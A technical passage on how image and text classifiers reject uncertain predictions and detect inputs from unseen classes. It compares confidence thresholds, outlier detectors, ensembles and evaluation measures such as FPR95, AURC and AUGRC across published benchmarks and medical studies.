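With a suitable threshold, the rejection rate can be used to estimate the error rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed this method in *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance* (2022) and called it average thresholded confidence. Estimating accuracy without labels is an older idea, and *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites work from 2004 that used disagreement between models.

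The developer first sets the threshold on labelled clean data so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. If the model gets 80 of 1,000 clean images wrong, the developer sets the threshold so that 80 images fall below it, though not necessarily the same 80. The developer then applies this threshold to unlabelled new data. If 2,100 of 10,000 new images fall below it, the estimated error rate is 21%.

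The rejection rate equals the error rate when as many correct predictions fall below the threshold as wrong predictions fall above it. The choice of threshold makes these two numbers equal on clean data, but they may differ on corrupted data. Suppose a classifier makes 80 errors on 1,000 clean inputs, and 50 of them fall below the threshold, along with 30 correct predictions. Blurring the inputs then raises the number of errors to 300. If 220 of these errors fall below the threshold, along with 80 correct predictions, the rejection rate still matches the error rate of 30%. If the blur produces mostly confident errors, so that only 100 errors and 40 correct predictions fall below the threshold, the rejection rate is 14% while the error rate is 30%.

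Even if the rejection rate estimates the error rate perfectly, this does not show that the model rejects the inputs it misclassifies. In the earlier example, models A and B both have rejection rates equal to the error rate, although model B rejected inputs at random.

Kalita and Singh tested the method with four networks on six kinds of corruption at five severities. Accuracy estimates from thresholded confidence were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.1 for average confidence and 12.4 for the thresholded consistency score. The thresholded confidence estimate was therefore useful, but not precise enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 86%.

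Confident errors are the main danger in estimating accuracy from confidence. Average confidence overstates accuracy by the amount of overconfidence, which was 38 points for the fourteen networks on noisy images. Counting every prediction above a threshold as correct can fail in the same way, because it includes confident errors. In Jung and Lau's test with deliberately altered images, the rejection rate was 9.2% and the error rate was 82.3%. Inputs from unseen classes cause the same problem, since every prediction the model accepts for them is wrong but counts as correct.

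Later methods are meant to improve the score. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models and uses the result in place of the missing labels. Because the combined predictions are sometimes wrong too, it fits a threshold to compensate and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs that score below it. Combining the models should catch some of the errors that one model makes confidently, but not those that both make.

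Two related tasks, choosing between models and detecting that the data had changed, were easier. A developer may not need an estimate from the new data to choose a model, because the 13 models that Kalita and Singh compared ranked almost identically by accuracy on clean and corrupted inputs. Kalita and Singh also set the threshold for a confidence alarm using one group of corruptions and tested the alarm on different ones. Its success rates on changed and unchanged data averaged 94%.

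An alarm of this kind can prompt someone to label a sample of the new inputs. If the true error rate is 20%, the rate measured on 400 randomly chosen inputs will be within about 4 percentage points of it 95% of the time, regardless of how the corruption has affected the model's confidence.

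## Experiments with classes the model never saw

Experiments with unseen classes are simpler to score than those with corrupted inputs, because no prediction can be right and researchers only have to count how many inputs pass the threshold.

### The 95% test

The usual experiment needs a trained classifier and two sets of test inputs. One set contains familiar inputs, such as the CIFAR-10 test images. The other contains inputs that show none of the known classes, such as photographs of rooms and landscapes. The researcher then takes three steps:

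1. Compute the model's confidence on every input in both sets.
2. Set τ so that 95% of the familiar inputs pass.
3. Count the share of inputs from unseen classes that also pass.

The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs a model accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It is 0% for a perfect score and 95% for a score that cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Rejecting the same share of familiar inputs with every model makes the results comparable, but the 5% is arbitrary and does not reflect how much harm an error does or how much work a review takes.

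Hendrycks and Gimpel made confidence the baseline for such tests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls their baseline "nontrivial to surpass". Their main measure was the AUROC rather than the 95% convention. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. It was 95% for a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of scenes, and 91% for a CIFAR-100 network. Unseen classes that resembled the known ones were harder to detect. A text classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics ranked right predictions above wrong ones 89% of the time, but familiar topics above five new topics only 75% of the time.

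A classifier can have a high AUROC and still accept many unfamiliar inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, applied the 95% test to the same baseline. With a CIFAR-10 network and photographs from another collection, the AUROC was 95.3%, but 34.7% of the unfamiliar photographs passed. The same design trained on CIFAR-100 accepted between 68% and 85% of them, depending on the collection. That network misclassified 22% of its familiar test images, compared with 5% for the CIFAR-10 network. A network that is unsure about many familiar images needs a low τ to pass 95% of them, and a low τ lets more unfamiliar images through.

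In an extreme case, another CIFAR-100 network accepted 99% of random-noise images despite an AUROC of 84%. The noise images had lower confidence scores than most familiar images, but hardly any scored below the threshold that rejected the lowest-scoring 5% of familiar images.

The "unseen" classes must also be absent from training. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 33%, worse than guessing, in a test on document images. The test counted memos as an unseen class, but the model had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROC was 91%. A check for this kind of leak flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of data sets, and that pair was hard for other reasons.

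### Which label, or from elsewhere?

Softmax probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so they describe what the input is if it belongs to one of those classes. Let u be the chance that it belongs to none of them, and let m be the true probability of the predicted class if it does belong to one. The prediction is then right with probability

$$(1-u)\,m$$

Confidence estimates only m, and Li and colleagues base a general criticism of the field on this limitation. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether the input comes from outside the known classes. Training favours features that distinguish the known classes, and an input from an unseen class can have those features too.

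In one demonstration, a small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks confidently classified many images of dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for dogs had almost the same distribution as its scores for real trucks, so any threshold that rejected most of the dogs would also have rejected most of the trucks. The dog images were ordinary photographs, so this failure does not require the extreme inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks.

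In a larger test, Li and colleagues applied the 95% convention to 14 ImageNet models and three collections of unfamiliar images: new object categories, textures, and plants and animals. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar images passed a confidence threshold. Thresholds on entropy and on two scores computed from the logits each let through more than 60%.

The rejection rate rose from 5% on familiar images to 33.5% on unfamiliar ones. The classifier still gave wrong answers for the other two thirds of the unfamiliar images, but a developer who saw only the rejection rates might be reassured by the sevenfold rise.

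Some unseen classes did not lower the classifier's confidence. It was about as confident on striped textures as on familiar images, and every score based on logits separated the two groups about as well as chance.

Low confidence also made some images of known classes look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, and models are appropriately less confident about them. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish these photographs from images of new object categories, the AUROC was only about 0.6. This is evidence against using confidence to detect new classes, but weaker evidence against using it to reject predictions, because the model may well misclassify a photograph with two plausible labels. For this reason, some researchers argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal.

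Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the 95% setting, it accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering collection, depending on the score. The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the caption collection uses the same three labels and the model can still classify those pairs correctly. The second collection is labelled for a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a query.

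### Information that the score does not use

A network's internal features often contain more information about unfamiliar inputs than its confidence does. Many detectors therefore measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues found two problems with this approach.

The features of unseen classes sometimes overlap with those of known classes. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and a distance score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54.

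In other cases the features differ in only a few directions, and the others add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues chose the best directions for each unfamiliar collection by looking at examples from it, which a developer could not do in advance. On the collection of new object categories, this raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for new objects made the score worse at detecting textures, plants and animals.

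Balachandran found the same pattern in a separate set of 19 tests. A linear classifier fitted with labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. None of the detectors fitted on familiar data alone came close. Balachandran presents this as support for Li and colleagues, but stresses that a leak like the one with the memos is a separate problem, which a better test removes.

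### Training on outliers

If a developer needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, an obvious remedy is to add some to the training data. Outlier exposure, the best-known method, trains the network to give them equal probabilities for all K classes. With ℓ as the usual classification loss, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), \text{uniform})\big]$$

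Here f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct label, and α sets how much weight the outliers get.

Li and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one in the usual way and one with added outliers from a collection of small photographs. Training with outliers improved detection on most of six unfamiliar collections, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs. It also lowered accuracy on familiar images, and lowered it by more than 10 points on altered images of the known classes, such as noisy or blurred ones. The network had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of pictures, including some that resemble familiar objects in an unusual form. For a system that receives both blurred images and images of new objects, the lost accuracy can cancel the benefit of better detection.

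The improvement in detection may also be smaller than published results suggest. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, examined detectors that are added to trained classifiers and fitted using outliers. Researchers commonly test such a detector on new images from the collection that supplied the outliers. Lee and Kang compared this with a test on a collection the detector had never seen. The table gives the average AUROC.

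| Detector | CIFAR-100, same collection | CIFAR-100, new collection | ImageNet, same collection | ImageNet, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score, no outliers | 80.8% | 80.8% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Fitted combination of 13 scores | 85.2% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Linear classifier fitted on all features | 94.5% | 74.7% | 98.9% | 91.7% |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that did best in the usual test did worst on a new collection, six points below a score that used no outliers. It had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. On ImageNet it still gained 2.5 points on a new collection, about a quarter of its gain in the usual test. The gap between the two tests shrank as Lee and Kang fitted the detectors on more collections, and it was still shrinking when they ran out of collections.

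Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection caused no such gap. This is reassuring for simpler methods such as that of Liang and colleagues, which raises the softmax temperature and slightly alters each image to increase the model's confidence. The alteration tends to have a larger effect on familiar images. In their CIFAR-10 example, the method reduced the acceptance rate for unfamiliar images from 34.7% to 4.3%, although they had tuned its two settings on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar collection.

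Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting defects from the sound of industrial machines. Recordings of working machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, so a varied set of recordings from faulty machines is much harder to collect.

New classes from the same field as the known ones are the hardest to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested classifiers that each specialised in one type of image. At the 95% setting, one distance-based detector accepted only 1.1% of images from other fields but 81.2% of images from held-out classes in the same field, a weakness that a test using only images from other fields would have missed.

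### An extra class

A network with a "none of the above" class, like the one Rashid and colleagues added, can learn something about u directly. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

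This experiment used only two kinds of outlier, so it shows how the method can fail but not how often. Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on a far more varied collection, and it did much better. More varied outliers help, but a developer can't easily check whether they cover what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where each unexpected situation is different.

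### Ensembles and mutual information

Ensembles and Bayesian models offer a way to detect unfamiliar inputs without training on outliers. Their mutual information, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between possible models, should be high where the training data provide little information. Li and colleagues object that mutual information measures uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unseen classes exist.

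A two-class example shows the effect. Suppose a Bayesian model gives an input a probability p for the first class, and its uncertainty about the gap between the two logits has a small variance v. The mutual information is then approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,v$$

In simple models, v is proportional to 1/n for n training examples. If p is 0.73 and v is 0.25 after 1,000 examples, the mutual information is about 0.025. After 100,000 examples it is about 0.00025. The input may belong to an unseen class and be just as unfamiliar as before, but the model's estimate of 0.73 now has almost no uncertainty. With unlimited familiar data, mutual information would be zero for every input, and a rule based on it would flag none as unfamiliar.

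Li and colleagues showed this with a network that had a Bayesian last layer and three classes (airplane, dog and truck). As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. The demonstration is small, and the argument has a gap because it assumes that familiar data eventually determine all the weights. Familiar data don't determine the weight of a feature that never varies in them, so the models can go on disagreeing about inputs in which that feature is present.

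Separately trained deep networks may disagree in this way even with large training sets, which would fit the ensembles' success with new newsgroup topics in Ovadia and colleagues' tests. The objection shows that mutual information does not measure unfamiliarity, but ensembles can still be useful.

### Larger and more accurate models

Large models trained on broad collections of images are better at rejecting unfamiliar inputs. In Li and colleagues' tests, the share of texture images that passed a confidence threshold fell from 71% with a small network, ResNet-18, to 48% with ViT-G/14, a very large model trained on images from across the internet. The larger model had learned more features, so it had more ways to distinguish new things from known ones. But progress was slow on new object categories, and even a classifier fitted on examples of both known and new categories could not fully separate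 them using the largest model's features.

Some of the apparent progress comes from data leakage. Several of the best models had trained on a larger version of ImageNet before fine-tuning on the 1,000 standard classes, and the larger version contains the categories that the test treats as new. Their AUROC on those categories was much higher than that of other models with similar accuracy. A developer may welcome the benefit of broader training, but the test then no longer measures how a model handles classes it never saw.

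Higher accuracy on familiar images does not always improve detection of unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 networks with the same design and ImageNet training images but different training methods, testing 21 scores on eight unfamiliar collections. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard network, 76%, and then declined slightly. Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending training images, narrow the range of the top logits and make familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

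### The case for confidence

Despite their criticism, Li and colleagues describe confidence as highly competitive with more complicated scores. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, however, confidence ranked in the lower part of the list on average, although no score was best for every network. Their more detailed results show what confidence does well. They separated the familiar images a network classified correctly from those it got wrong and calculated the AUROC for each comparison.

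| Score | Right vs wrong familiar images | Right familiar vs unfamiliar images | Wrong familiar vs unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Statistics from all layers (GRAM) | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Confidence was the best of these three scores at separating correct predictions from unfamiliar images, and by far the best at finding errors on familiar images. Its poor result in the last column matters little for a system that should reject both misclassified familiar images and unfamiliar ones. GRAM was excellent at detecting unfamiliar images but no better than chance at finding errors on familiar ones, so a system that used it alone would accept misclassified familiar images as readily as correctly classified ones.

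Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar division across two families of networks and four training sets. Simple probability scores were best at catching misclassified inputs. Other scores were better at detecting unseen classes, though which scores did better depended on the network and on how different the new images were.

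They also showed that a developer can choose among scores without any unfamiliar examples. They predicted a shortlist of suitable scores from how tightly a network groups its training images by class. The average shortfall from the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller for the best score on the shortlist than for any single fixed score. This helps a developer get more out of a network trained only on familiar data, though the limits that Li and colleagues describe remain.

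### How the mix of inputs changes the risk

FPR95 and AUROC treat familiar and unfamiliar inputs as separate groups, so neither depends on how common each group is. Selective risk does. Let q be the share of inputs from unseen classes. Suppose the threshold accepts a share a of familiar inputs, with an error rate r among those accepted, and a share b of inputs from unseen classes. Then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{(1-q)\,a\,r + q\,b}{(1-q)\,a + q\,b}$$

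The example system has a = 95%, r = 5% and b = 66.5%, the average acceptance rate that Li and colleagues found. The model and τ are the same in every row of the table.

| Inputs from unseen classes | Rejection rate | Selective risk | Share of rejections from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 6% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 43% |
| 50% | 19.3% | 44.1% | 87% |

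When the share of inputs from unseen classes rises from 0% to 10%, the rejection rate increases by less than three percentage points, but selective risk more than doubles. If the classifier used a better score and accepted only 6% of inputs from unseen classes, selective risk would be 5.7% when those classes made up 10% of inputs and 10.6% when they made up 50%.

The proportion of inputs from unseen classes also affects how reviewers of rejected inputs judge the system. If 1% of inputs come from unseen classes, about 94% of the rejected inputs belong to known classes, and a reviewer may conclude that the system is too cautious. The same threshold would look very different on a benchmark in which half the inputs are unfamiliar.

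### Combining two scores

Since a prediction is right with probability (1 − u)m, a good rejection rule needs estimates of both u and m. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best such rule from costs. In the terms used for Chow's rule, an accepted error on a known class costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If accepting an input from an unseen class costs d, the system should reject when

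$$(1-u)(1-m) + u\,d > c$$

The left side is the expected loss from giving an answer. If u is zero, the rule is Chow's. If d is 1, the rule rejects inputs whose m is below τ/(1 − u), so the confidence threshold for each input rises with the chance that the input is from an unseen class. A single threshold on confidence can therefore be wrong even if the model's probabilities for the known classes are perfect.

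The value of u depends on the share of inputs that come from unseen classes. Suppose c is 0.1, d is 1, and a picture has a confidence of 98%. Suppose also that such pictures are ten times as common among familiar inputs as among inputs from unseen classes. If 1% of all inputs come from unseen classes, u is 0.1% and the expected loss from answering is 0.02, which is below c, so the system should answer. If half of all inputs do, u is 9.1% and the expected loss is 0.11, which is above c, so the system should reject the same picture.

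In practice, nobody knows u, so Narasimhan and colleagues used existing unfamiliarity scores in its place. They tested the resulting rule on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, counted accepting an unfamiliar image as three times as bad as accepting a misclassified familiar one, and averaged the risk over all rejection rates. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, both versions of the rule beat confidence alone on all five unfamiliar collections.

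On ImageNet, the choice of unfamiliarity score mattered more than the rule. One version measured how much of an image's features lay outside the directions in which familiar features vary. It beat confidence on five of eight collections and did worse on the other three. On photographs of faces, it lowered the average risk from 0.24 to 0.15. The other version used the overall size of the features and was worse than confidence on all eight. The rule is optimal only if its estimates are accurate, and a poor estimate of u can give worse results than ignoring u.

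Narasimhan and colleagues also estimated u from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar unlabelled images, like those a system collects in use. When a tenth of these images came from the same unfamiliar collection as the test images, the average risk was 28% to 45% lower than with confidence alone. The gain could disappear when that tenth came from a different collection. In tests with pictures of house numbers, the risk was 0.22 when the unlabelled images included house numbers and 0.32 when they included miscellaneous photographs instead, slightly worse than the 0.31 for confidence alone.

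## Benchmarks and audits: which measures tell good rejection from bad

Many published tests of a rejection rule use two measures, the rejection rate and the accuracy on accepted inputs. Ramalingam, Riaz and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, report both for a network that has a Bayesian last layer and grades retinal photographs on a five-step scale of damage from diabetes. With a rejection threshold of τ = 0.7, the network rejected 25.5% of the validation images and graded 89.9% of the rest correctly. The researchers conclude that rejecting uncertain predictions made the system safer.

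### What two numbers leave open

Out of every 1,000 images, this system accepted 745 and graded 670 of those correctly. The published table doesn't include the accuracy without rejection, so we can't tell how many of the 255 rejected images the system would have graded correctly.

| Right answers among the 255 rejected | Accuracy without rejection | Effect of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.0% | Removed only errors |
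| 229 | 89.9% | Same as rejecting at random |
| 255 | 92.5% | Removed only right answers |

The two reported numbers fit an excellent rejection rule, a useless one and a harmful one equally well.

Another figure gives an indirect clue. Ramalingam and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 2.2 percentage points over the whole validation set. Every rejected prediction had a confidence below 70%. Even if the entire gap came from underconfidence on the rejected images, at most 78.5% of those predictions could have been right, which puts the accuracy without rejection at 87.0% or less. Rejection therefore probably did better than chance. (This assumes that no confidence group in their calculation straddled 0.7.)

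The paper describes trying thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 but tabulates results only for 0.7 and doesn't explain that choice. The ordinary network also had higher overall accuracy than the version with the Bayesian layer, so part of any gain from rejection may only recover accuracy lost by adding that layer. The paper concludes that the model is robust to noise and blur but reports no measurements on noisy or blurred images.

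### A report with all four counts

Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, report enough to judge their rejection rule. Their network decides whether a slice of a prostate scan shows significant cancer. It was right on 79.3% of 2,303 slices from 410 patients. With the threshold set at τ = 0.8, the system rejected 19.2% of the slices and was right on 94.6% of the rest.

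| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,760 | 101 |
| Rejected | 65 | 377 |

The rule rejected 79% of the errors and under 4% of the correct predictions. Its rejection quality, as defined by Condessa and colleagues, is about 22, compared with 1 for random rejection. Of the 101 errors it accepted, 99 were false alarms and two were missed cancers.

Hao and colleagues chose the threshold τ through "repeated experiments" and had no separate group of patients on which to test it. The resulting bias is probably small, because the score already ranks the slices and τ only sets the cutoff. But results at a single threshold don't show how well the rule would work if a hospital could review only 10% of slices. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that a complete assessment would need several thresholds.

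Their τ also isn't a threshold on the largest class probability. They ran the network 50 times on each slice with Monte Carlo dropout, measured the variance D of the outputs, and used the score

$$C = 1 - \frac{D}{0.25}$$

If all 50 runs gave a cancer probability of 50%, the variance would be zero and the slice would get the highest possible score, even though the network gave both answers equal probability. A threshold of 0.8 on this score therefore means something quite different from a threshold of 0.8 on confidence.

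The network was right on only 14.8% of the rejected slices, far below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, so reversing its answers on those slices would have made 85.2% of them correct. Hao and colleagues found that inflamed or bleeding benign tissue can look like a tumour, which may explain many of the 251 rejected false alarms, but the rejected slices also included 126 missed cancers. A pattern this strong needs checking on new patients before anyone relies on it.

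Hao and colleagues also compare the 94.6% with a senior radiologist's 90.8%, but the radiologist's figure covers all 2,303 slices. The radiologist's accuracy on the 1,861 slices that the system accepted was between 88.6% and 100%, depending on how many of the radiologist's 212 errors were on those slices.

### Risk–coverage curves and the area under them

A risk–coverage curve shows how a rejection rule performs at every threshold. To draw one, a researcher sorts the test predictions from the highest score to the lowest, accepts them one at a time, and plots selective risk against coverage after each step. Random rejection gives a flat line at the classifier's overall error rate. A useful score gives a curve that starts near zero and climbs to that rate at full coverage.

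Researchers who compare many methods usually want one number per method. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. With r(c) as the selective risk at coverage c,

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average puts far too much weight on the few most confident errors. At low coverage the system has accepted very few predictions, so a single error among them makes the selective risk shoot up. They propose averaging the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, which is the quantity E in Chow's analysis. They call it the generalized risk, and the area under its curve is the AUGRC:

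$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,r(c)\,dc$$

A small example shows the difference. Classifiers C and D each make five predictions, three right and two wrong. When the predictions are ranked from most to least confident, C's errors are second and fifth, and D's are third and fourth.

| Predictions accepted | C: selective risk | C: generalized risk | D: selective risk | D: generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
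| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.257** | **0.160** | **0.207** | **0.160** |

(The areas assume straight lines between the points and zero risk at zero coverage.) A right prediction can be paired with a wrong one in six ways, and each classifier gives the right one higher confidence in four of them. By that count, the two classifiers rank their predictions equally well, and they have the same AUGRC. C's AURC is a quarter higher because one of its errors has the second-highest confidence.

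The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Among 1,000 predictions ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in 500th place, but only about twice as much to the AUGRC.

A few very confident errors can reverse a comparison between two methods. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout with a score from a network trained to abstain on difficult images. The second network was more accurate and its score separated errors from correct predictions better, but it had the worse AURC. The main cause was four very confident errors out of 446, and such errors came from images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. When they ranked 13 scores on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six.

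A system that will answer only its most confident 10% of cases must avoid errors among its highest-confidence predictions, so the heavier weight is appropriate there. But a developer who knows the intended coverage can instead report the selective risk at that coverage. Traub and colleagues also suggest computing the area only over the range of coverage that matters. The two areas are most useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold.

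### Why good error detection can accompany a worse classifier

Another common measure is the AUROC for errors, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ignores how many errors the classifier makes. This doesn't matter when comparing two scores from the same trained classifier, but many methods change the training and so produce a different set of errors.

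Suppose a classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 inputs and has an AUROC of 90% for detecting errors. A new training method makes it fail on 50 more inputs, all with lower confidence than any right prediction. If the old errors rank as before, the AUROC rises to 95% because half the errors are now easy to catch, even though nothing has improved and people have to review 50 more cases.

AUGRC avoids this trap. Traub and colleagues show that it depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for errors A:

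$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term comes from errors that rank above correct predictions, and the second is what would remain if the ranking were perfect. Raising either the accuracy or the AUROC alone always lowers the total. In the example, the AUGRC worsens from 0.0060 to 0.0095 even though the AUROC improves.

Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case in published methods. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability of the true class, and its inventors had reported that it detected errors better than Monte Carlo dropout. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this on clean CIFAR-100 images, where AUROC was 88.9% for ConfidNet and 87.5% for dropout-averaged confidence. But dropout also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%. Dropout's AURC was lower than ConfidNet's, at 0.067 compared with 0.073, so it let through fewer errors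 on average.

### FD-Shifts: one test for four research fields

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare scores from research on misclassified inputs, outlier detection, Bayesian uncertainty and selective classification. They used six training sets, which included tissue slides, photographs from wildlife cameras and the familiar small pictures. The tests covered four kinds of input:

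- clean images from the same source as the training data
- new varieties of known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of a known animal or tissue from another hospital
- 15 types of corruption at five strengths
- unseen classes, some similar to the known ones and some from unrelated collections

They ran most experiments five times, with convolutional networks and with a vision transformer, a newer design that had first trained on ImageNet.

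No published method beat plain confidence across the full range of tests. Confidence, either from a single pass or averaged with dropout, was the best score or close to it on every clean test set and under every change except unseen classes. Three specialised methods, including ConfidNet, did not reliably beat it even on the data sets their inventors had used.

Outlier detectors did best when the new images came from an unrelated collection and much worse elsewhere. With the transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 supplying the unseen classes, a distance score had an AURC of 0.219, slightly better than the 0.238 for confidence (lower is better). On new varieties of known classes, the distance score did much worse than confidence, with an AURC of 0.158 compared with 0.070.

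Jaeger and colleagues did not find the expected difference between the two parts of entropy, mutual information and expected entropy. Mutual information should be the better guide to unseen classes, and expected entropy to ambiguous familiar images. But when a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on house numbers, mutual information ranked right predictions above unfamiliar images 90.4% of the time, and expected entropy did so 96.2% of the time. Entropy scores also had no general advantage over dropout-averaged confidence.

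### Reading the numbers for CIFAR-10

For plain confidence with the convolutional network, the AURC times 1,000 was 5.6 on clean CIFAR-10 images, 93 on corrupted ones and 429 when the test included house numbers. Most of the increase to 429 comes from the mix of images in the test, so it does not by itself show that confidence fails worst on unseen classes.

The last test set contained 26,032 pictures of house numbers and about 8,500 familiar images, so three quarters of all predictions were bound to be wrong. No ranking, however good, can give a low AURC on such a mix. If a share a of the predictions is right and the score puts all of them above the wrong ones, the area is still

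$$\text{lowest AURC} = (1-a) + a\ln a$$

The table compares this minimum, and the value for random rejection, with what Jaeger and colleagues measured. All the areas are multiplied by 1,000.

| Test images | Share right | Random rejection | Perfect ranking | Confidence | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.3% | 57 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 93.7% |
| Corrupted | 72.8% | 272 | At least 41 | 93 | 86.5% |
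| Clean and house numbers | 24.6% | 754 | 409 | 429 | 95.8% |

Confidence was close to a perfect ranking on the house numbers and furthest from one on the corrupted images, where the network's errors looked more like its right answers. When 10,000 small photographs replaced the 26,032 house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) was 198, compared with about 184 for a perfect ranking. AURC is therefore a fair way to compare scores on one test set, but readers also need the accuracy on each set to tell which kind of unfamiliar input a score handles worst.

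Accuracy also explains most of the difference in AURC between the two kinds of network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the transformer's AURC was 9.8, about a tenth of the convolutional network's. The transformer classified 93.2% of those images correctly, compared with 72.8% for the convolutional network. Jaeger and colleagues found that, over all the data sets, the transformer ranked its errors about as well as the convolutional networks did, and that its advantage came mainly from making fewer errors.

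### Scoring errors instead of outliers

Jaeger and colleagues object to the usual outlier test because most papers that use it state a different goal, stopping a classifier from making wrong predictions unnoticed. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed that was missing from its training data, the prediction should be accepted, but an outlier test may count accepting it as a failure. If it labels a familiar bear "ape", an outlier test counts accepting the mistake as a success.

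The outlier label is also hard to define unless the image belongs to a new class. Someone has to decide how much blur, or how unusual a breed, makes an image of a known class an outlier, while checking whether the classifier was right doesn't require that decision.

Outlier labels are the right basis for scoring some tasks, such as searching unlabelled data for anomalies, where there is no classifier whose errors could be counted. Li and colleagues would also need these labels, because they want to detect new classes as such. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person should be judged by its errors instead. Jaeger and colleagues still make one concession to outlier testing. In their tests with unseen classes, they leave out the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, so that the result shows how well a score handles the new classes. A deployed system can't leave these out, so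 its accepted predictions include errors on both familiar images and new classes.

### Rankings spoiled by rounding

Jaeger and colleagues found a technical fault that had made plain confidence look worse than it is. They had stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, which made confidence much worse at ranking errors. Going back to the standard 32 bits fixed only part of the problem.

The cause is rounding in the softmax function. With two classes and a gap of g between their logits, the larger probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so once the gap exceeds about 17, the computer rounds the result to exactly 1. Predictions with gaps of 18 and 30 then have the same confidence, and no confidence threshold can separate them. With 64-bit numbers, this rounding starts at a gap of about 37.

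Accurate modern networks suffer most because their gaps are so large. The table shows the results on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Precision | Predictions affected | AURC × 1,000 | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 32-bit | 1.5% | 5.62 | 93.7% |
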